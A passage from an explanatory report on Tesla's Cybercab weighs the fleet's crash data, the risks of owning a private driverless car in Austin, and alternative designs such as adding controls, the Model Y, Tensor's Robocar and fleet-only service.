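Other figures from customers' cars are a poor guide to the Cybercab's safety, whether they look good or bad. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, calls the 236 driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, a record. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identify further deaths and complain that federal records remain redacted. Tesla says that cars using its supervised software have one-ninth as many major collisions as the American average.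 Motorhead says that Tesla's methods undercount crashes and that miles per collision have been falling. Some of that decline may be because drivers are using the software more in cities, where its share of miles rose from 36% to 42% in under a year.

All these numbers are for software and a human working together. Software that would be dangerous alone can have an excellent record if the human catches most of its mistakes. But the two together can also do worse than either should on its own, if the human is looking at a phone.

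### Does the record justify expansion?

In July, a Wells Fargo analyst asked Tesla why it still had only dozens of driverless cars. The Standard reports that the company wanted to sort out problems "in a smaller fleet in a controlled manner" before deploying many more, and Elluswamy said that even a few cars can cover a lot of miles. Tesla has since expanded the fleet to more than a thousand cars.

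Tesla's case for expanding is reasonable, though limited. It began slowly, the crash rate did not visibly rise as the mileage grew, and by its own account it had not been at fault for any injury. A company needs many cars on the road to collect 250 million miles, so no driverless service could grow if it needed proof about deaths before expanding. Waymo also had to expand without that proof.

Dow replied in September that 380,000 miles is less than an average American drives in a lifetime, and that even a million is a small sample. He was right that such samples are too small to prove much. The stronger criticism is that outsiders have to take so much on trust. Tesla chose which incidents were "notable", redacted its crash accounts for months, and announced 10 million miles without saying who was in the cars. An expansion based on safety data would be easier to defend if outsiders could check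 the data.

NHTSA's published reports also lag behind the fleet's mileage. Motorhead's count of crashes stops in September, when Tesla had driven nearly 2 million miles. Tesla drove around four-fifths of the 10 million miles after that, so the public cannot yet tell whether the period of fastest growth was as safe as the months before it.

### From Tesla's fleet to a private driveway

A private Cybercab in Austin would drive the same streets as the taxis, presumably with much the same software, so most of the taxi fleet's safety record should apply to it. On a regular commute, a private car may even face easier driving than a taxi, which has to pick up passengers all over the city.

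Upkeep is the main reason for caution. Tesla can inspect its taxis and take one out of service because a tire is worn or a camera has shifted slightly. An owner might not notice either problem, or might drive anyway to get to work. Tesla can reduce this risk by making the car test itself and refuse to drive when it fails, which would improve safety but sometimes make owners miss meetings. Driveways and home garages are a smaller worry. Collisions there will usually be slow, but they are also where the owner's children are most likely to be near the car.

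An owner who rides 20 miles a day covers 7,300 miles a year. At the fleet's crash rate through September, they could expect a reportable crash about once in 11 years, probably a minor one. Most people would tolerate that risk, though they cannot reduce it by driving more carefully.

The first private cars will add almost no evidence about safety. Ten owners riding 20 miles a day would cover 73,000 miles in a year and could expect about one reportable crash in total. Even if they had none, private Cybercabs could still be several times as crash-prone as Tesla's taxis. A thousand owners would cover 7.3 million miles a year, enough to reveal a large difference in crash rates within months, provided that Tesla reports private cars separately from its own.

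## Would another design make a private driverless car usable sooner?

Many of a Cybercab owner's problems come from the missing controls rather than the driving software. With a steering wheel and pedals, the car would have the foot brake that NHTSA's rules require, and the owner could back it out of a blocked intersection or drive it from Austin to San Antonio. But the controls would not make driverless operation available any sooner, and the owner would have to drive the car like any other until the maker turned that on.

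### A Cybercab with a steering wheel

Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told Bloomberg on 28 October 2025 that the Cybercab "can have a steering wheel and pedals" if Tesla has to add them. The Model Y went on sale with both, although Denholm said in the same interview, carried in TTNews' *Tesla May Add Steering Wheel, Pedals to Cybercab After All*, that Tesla had first planned it without either.

Denholm had a reason to sound flexible, because she was asking shareholders to approve a very large pay package for Musk and some investors worried that Tesla had no ordinary car cheaper than the Model 3. Musk had called a regular $25,000 model "pointless" a year earlier. Stumpf (2025) notes in *'If We Have To'* that only a week before Denholm's interview, Musk had said the Cybercab would have no steering wheel or pedals.

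People kept seeing Cybercabs with steering wheels after that. Electrek's *Tesla Cybercabs spotted testing, unsurprisingly with steering wheels* (2025) describes two driving in tandem through Austin in December. EVWire later reported about 60 Cybercabs around the Texas factory, many of them with steering wheels. These cars show that Tesla can fit the controls, but test drivers need them, so the cars are weak evidence of what Tesla plans to sell. By June 2026 Tesla was testing the production version on Austin's streets without controls and with a safety monitor in the passenger seat, according to The Next Web's *Tesla starts testing its production Cybercab without steering wheel or pedals* (2026).

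Tesla's position is now firmer. On 3 September, Musk wrote on X that Cybercabs have no steering wheels or pedals and that Tesla designed them for "maximally efficient autonomous operation" (24/7 Wall St., *Tesla Cybercab Has No Steering Wheel or Pedals*, 2026). Denholm's "if" could still apply, because NHTSA could reject Tesla's certification before the new brake rule is ready. Otherwise, Tesla has little reason to change a car it is already building and selling.

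A car with manual controls would make a large difference to an owner who can drive. In the invented week in Austin, the owner could make every trip that the Cybercab couldn't make, including dinner in the suburb, by driving the part outside the operating area. Only the empty trip to fetch a partner would still need Tesla's permission.

The handover at the edge of the zone would need careful design. On the way to the suburb, the software would have to prompt the owner to take over a few minutes before the car got there. If the owner had fallen asleep, a Level 4 car would have to park inside the zone, some miles from the destination. The owner could drive the rest of the way after waking up.

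A steering wheel would also let the owner keep driving if the subscription lapsed, but only if Tesla left the rest of the car working. The current purchase agreement lets Tesla disable a Cybercab remotely after an unauthorized sale.

### What Tesla would lose

Tesla's case against controls rests on cost and the car's purpose. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said in February that the Cybercab would offer the lowest cost of transportation, "even beating public transport", according to Tesla North's *Tesla AI Chief* (2026). Tesla's head of design, Franz von Holzhausen, argues in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Tesla's Design for Manufacturing* that the best version of something cannot be a conversion of something else. He says Tesla learned this by designing the Model S as an electric car from the start.

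The argument is better for a taxi fleet than for a private owner. Suppose that a wheel, pedals, mirrors and a driver's airbag add $1,000 to the price (an illustrative figure), and that the owner rides 7,300 miles a year for ten years:

$1,000 ÷ 73,000 miles ≈ 1.4 cents a mile

The subscription costs the same owner far more:

($299 × 12) ÷ 7,300 miles ≈ 49 cents a mile

Most owners would pay 1.4 cents a mile for controls that let them drive outside Austin. But fitting them to a million taxis at $1,000 each would cost Tesla $1 billion, and passengers would not be allowed to use them. Tesla could fit controls only to private cars, but it would then have to crash-test, certify and stock parts for two versions, and the private one might sell only a few thousand a year.

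A Cybercab with controls might sell very well, but partly at the expense of Tesla's Model 3. Teslarati predicted this after the 2024 unveiling, when it reported that Tesla had no plans for such a version. The Autopian's *Tesla Really Doesn’t Want To Put A Steering Wheel In The Cybercab* argues that controls would make the car far more appealing to customers, especially if it cost less than a Model 3, as the current version does at $29,990.

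### Tesla's own Model Y

The Model Y, which Tesla already sells, could be used both with a driver and without one. Owners can drive it anywhere by hand or with FSD (Supervised), but none can yet use it unsupervised. Tesla hopes to allow unsupervised driving in some customers' cars from around the second quarter of 2027, at first inside its Robotaxi zones.

The Cybercab may therefore be usable without supervision before the Model Y is. If Tesla delivers a few in Austin this month and turns on their software, their owners will be able to sleep on the way to work several months before any Model Y owner can. During those months, a Model Y owner will still be able to make trips such as Austin to San Antonio and back, but will have to stay awake and supervise the car.

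Dow's complaint about a "useless" car doesn't apply to the Model Y at all, however late the software is.

Driving controls would make part of Tesla's remaining work less urgent. Musk said on 3 December that the software meant to let an owner free a stuck Cybercab was unfinished. In a Model Y, an owner who is on board and fit to drive can take the wheel, so Tesla would need that software only for empty cars and for passengers who can't drive. Tesla has nevertheless set a later date for the Model Y, so the unfinished software is evidently not the only thing delaying a general release.

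The mixed design is risky because the owner may read a book on one street but must watch the road on the next. Someone who misses the change could be reading while a Level 2 system drives with nobody supervising it. A Cybercab owner cannot make this mistake. Tesla could reduce the risk by making the car park at the boundary unless the owner has actively taken over, though owners would find this annoying on a route that crosses the boundary twice.

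Federal certification is much easier for a Model Y because it has the brake pedal, mirrors and steering wheel that the standards were written for. No federal standard tests how well software drives, so Tesla would not need to recertify the car to turn on unsupervised operation. Tesla would still need a California deployment permit for a Model Y that drives itself at Level 4, just as it would for a Cybercab, but a Californian could drive the Model Y manually in the meantime.

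### The Tensor Robocar

Tensor, a Silicon Valley company, designed its private car, the Robocar, for both manual and automated driving from the start, and promises Level 4 automation. The steering wheel folds away when the software drives and comes back for manual driving. The car is about 18 feet long and has five lidars, 17 outside cameras and six radars, according to *Nhà máy VinFast Hải Phòng chính thức sản xuất xe tự lái* (Yên Chi, 2026), a Vietnamese report on its production.

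No buyer has received Tensor's car yet. Tensor announced on 7 December that the Vietnamese carmaker VinFast had begun series production at its Hai Phong factory on 28 November. Deliveries should start in early 2027 in the United Arab Emirates, followed by the United States and the European Union. Tensor unveiled the car in August 2025 and, according to Automotive Dive, aimed to deliver it in the second half of 2026, so it has missed its first target. American buyers still have no firm delivery date.

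Tensor counts more than 8,000 pre-registrations and letters of intent, which indicate interest but are not sales. The company intends the car for robotaxi fleets as well as private customers, so a single letter from a fleet could account for many cars.

The Robocar may also drive itself in fewer places than "Level 4" suggests. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam's VinFast partners with Tensor to produce fully autonomous EVs*, citing Forbes, says that it will probably start on selected expressways and major roads, with the owner driving elsewhere. The Cybercab, by contrast, has kept mostly to slower city streets. On a trip to San Antonio, a Robocar owner might drive a few miles to the interstate, rest for most of the way, and drive again after leaving it. This would suit someone with a long commute, but not someone leaving a bar, who would still have to drive through the city.

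Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Tensor says its car meets federal safety standards and those for a Top Safety Pick+, an award from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. But Tensor said this long before production began, so it is probably a design goal rather than a test result. The folding wheel avoids the Cybercab's lack of controls but complicates crash protection. Tensor will presumably have to show that the person in the driver's seat is safe in a crash whether the wheel is folded or not.

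### General Motors, Toyota and Lucid

General Motors tried building a robotaxi without driving controls, like the Cybercab, and gave up. It asked NHTSA for an exemption for the vehicle, the Cruise Origin, and waited more than two years without a decision. In 2024 it scrapped the Origin and then stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service.

GM's next plan is for a car with a steering wheel. In October 2025, GM said it would introduce "eyes-off" highway driving in 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. This is a Level 3 system, so an owner could not sleep in the car or send it out empty. GM said in 2022 that it hoped to sell a personal autonomous vehicle by the middle of the decade, so even this more modest car is due later than that.

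Toyota and Waymo announced a preliminary agreement in April 2025 to explore using Waymo's technology in cars that people own. Waymo has by far the strongest safety evidence of any American driverless service, which would make such a car attractive. But the companies announced no model, level of automation or date, and customers had nothing to order.

Lucid, an electric-car maker, has given more detail about its plans for taxis than for private cars. In July 2025 it agreed with Uber and the software company Nuro to supply at least 20,000 vehicles for robotaxi service over six years. Lambert (2026) reports in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* that Bolt, a European ride-hailing company, plans at least 25,000 more, which will use Nvidia's software. Bolt's project will start with data collection in Madrid in 2027. For private customers, Lucid said in October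 2025 that it intended to offer Level 4 driving in its midsize cars, also with Nvidia, but set no date. Nuro also offers its software to makers of personal cars.

None of these announcements put a Level 4 car on sale to the public. The companies have given figures for their fleets, where they can choose the streets and keep staff on call, and have mostly postponed private cars.

### Keeping the car and selling rides

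A company can also keep every car and sell only rides, which has already given passengers the earliest access. Anyone in the Austin zone could ride in a Cybercab from September, when Condon reported dozens of them on the streets. In December, private buyers were still waiting for software to rescue a stuck Cybercab.

The company takes on the problems an owner would otherwise have, including the loss if a regulator orders the cars off the road. It can also promise NHTSA that it will keep direct control of its cars, as Zoox did. The passenger gives up having a particular car always available.

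Tesla could rent a Cybercab to one household by the month instead of selling it, though it has not offered to do so. The household would have the car to itself, and Tesla would still own it if the zone shrank or the certification failed. A rental would fit Tesla's current restrictions better than a sale does, since the company already wants to decide who may use the car and where.

The table compares the designs for an owner or passenger who can drive.

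| Design | Usable outside the operating area? | Usable if the software is suspended? | How hard is federal certification? | Who recovers a stuck car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercab as sold | No | No | Hard, with NHTSA questioning it now | Tesla, until owners get their own tools |
| Cybercab with wheel and pedals (not on sale) | Yes, by hand | Yes, by hand | Routine, but with new crash tests | The owner if on board, otherwise Tesla |
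| Model Y with unsupervised driving (target: second quarter of 2027) | Yes, by hand | Yes, by hand | Already done | The owner if on board, otherwise Tesla |
| Tensor Robocar (deliveries planned from early 2027) | Yes, by hand | Yes, by hand | Moderate, because of the folding wheel | The owner if on board, otherwise unclear |
| Fleet only | No | No, but the passenger has not bought a car | Depends on the car | The company |

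Every "yes" in the table would be a "no" for a blind person traveling alone. Controls are most useful to people who can already drive. The people who would gain most from a driverless car need a larger operating area and good remote support, and a steering wheel would help them mainly by letting a friend drive.

### A Model Y without controls

At the New York Times DealBook Summit on 18 November, Musk said Tesla would build a Model Y for groups of six or seven that, like the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. He thinks the two-seat Cybercab covers 90% of passenger miles, and the larger car would carry families and groups, according to Stumpf in *A Tesla Model Y Without A Steering Wheel Is Coming*. The ordinary Model Y will stay on sale.

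Musk gave no price or launch date and did not say whether the public could buy the car, as Potter notes in *Elon Musk Is Planning A Tesla Model Y With No Steering Wheel*. If Tesla did sell it privately, every answer in the Cybercab's row of the table would apply to it too. The limits would probably bother its owners more than Cybercab owners, because a household can keep a two-seater for commuting and use another car for other trips, but would want the seven-seater for vacations. Tesla already sells a six-seat Model Y L with a wheel and pedals for $61,990, which owners can drive out of town.

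The plan makes much more sense in a fleet. Robotaxi's current Model Ys carry up to four passengers, so a larger car would let a family of more than four take one taxi instead of two. The zone's boundary would restrict these trips no more than any other ride.

Buyers seem to prefer having a wheel. Potter cites a 2026 Cox Automotive survey in which 28% of American consumers chose full autonomy with the option to take over, the most popular answer. Another 10% chose a car that is fully driverless everywhere, down from 17% in 2016. Cox labels these choices Level 4 and Level 5, which is slightly misleading, since the Cybercab is a Level 4 car that doesn't let its occupants take over. Tesla has so far declined to make the Cybercab the kind of car the 28% chose, but it may be able to offer one next year in the ordinary Model Y.
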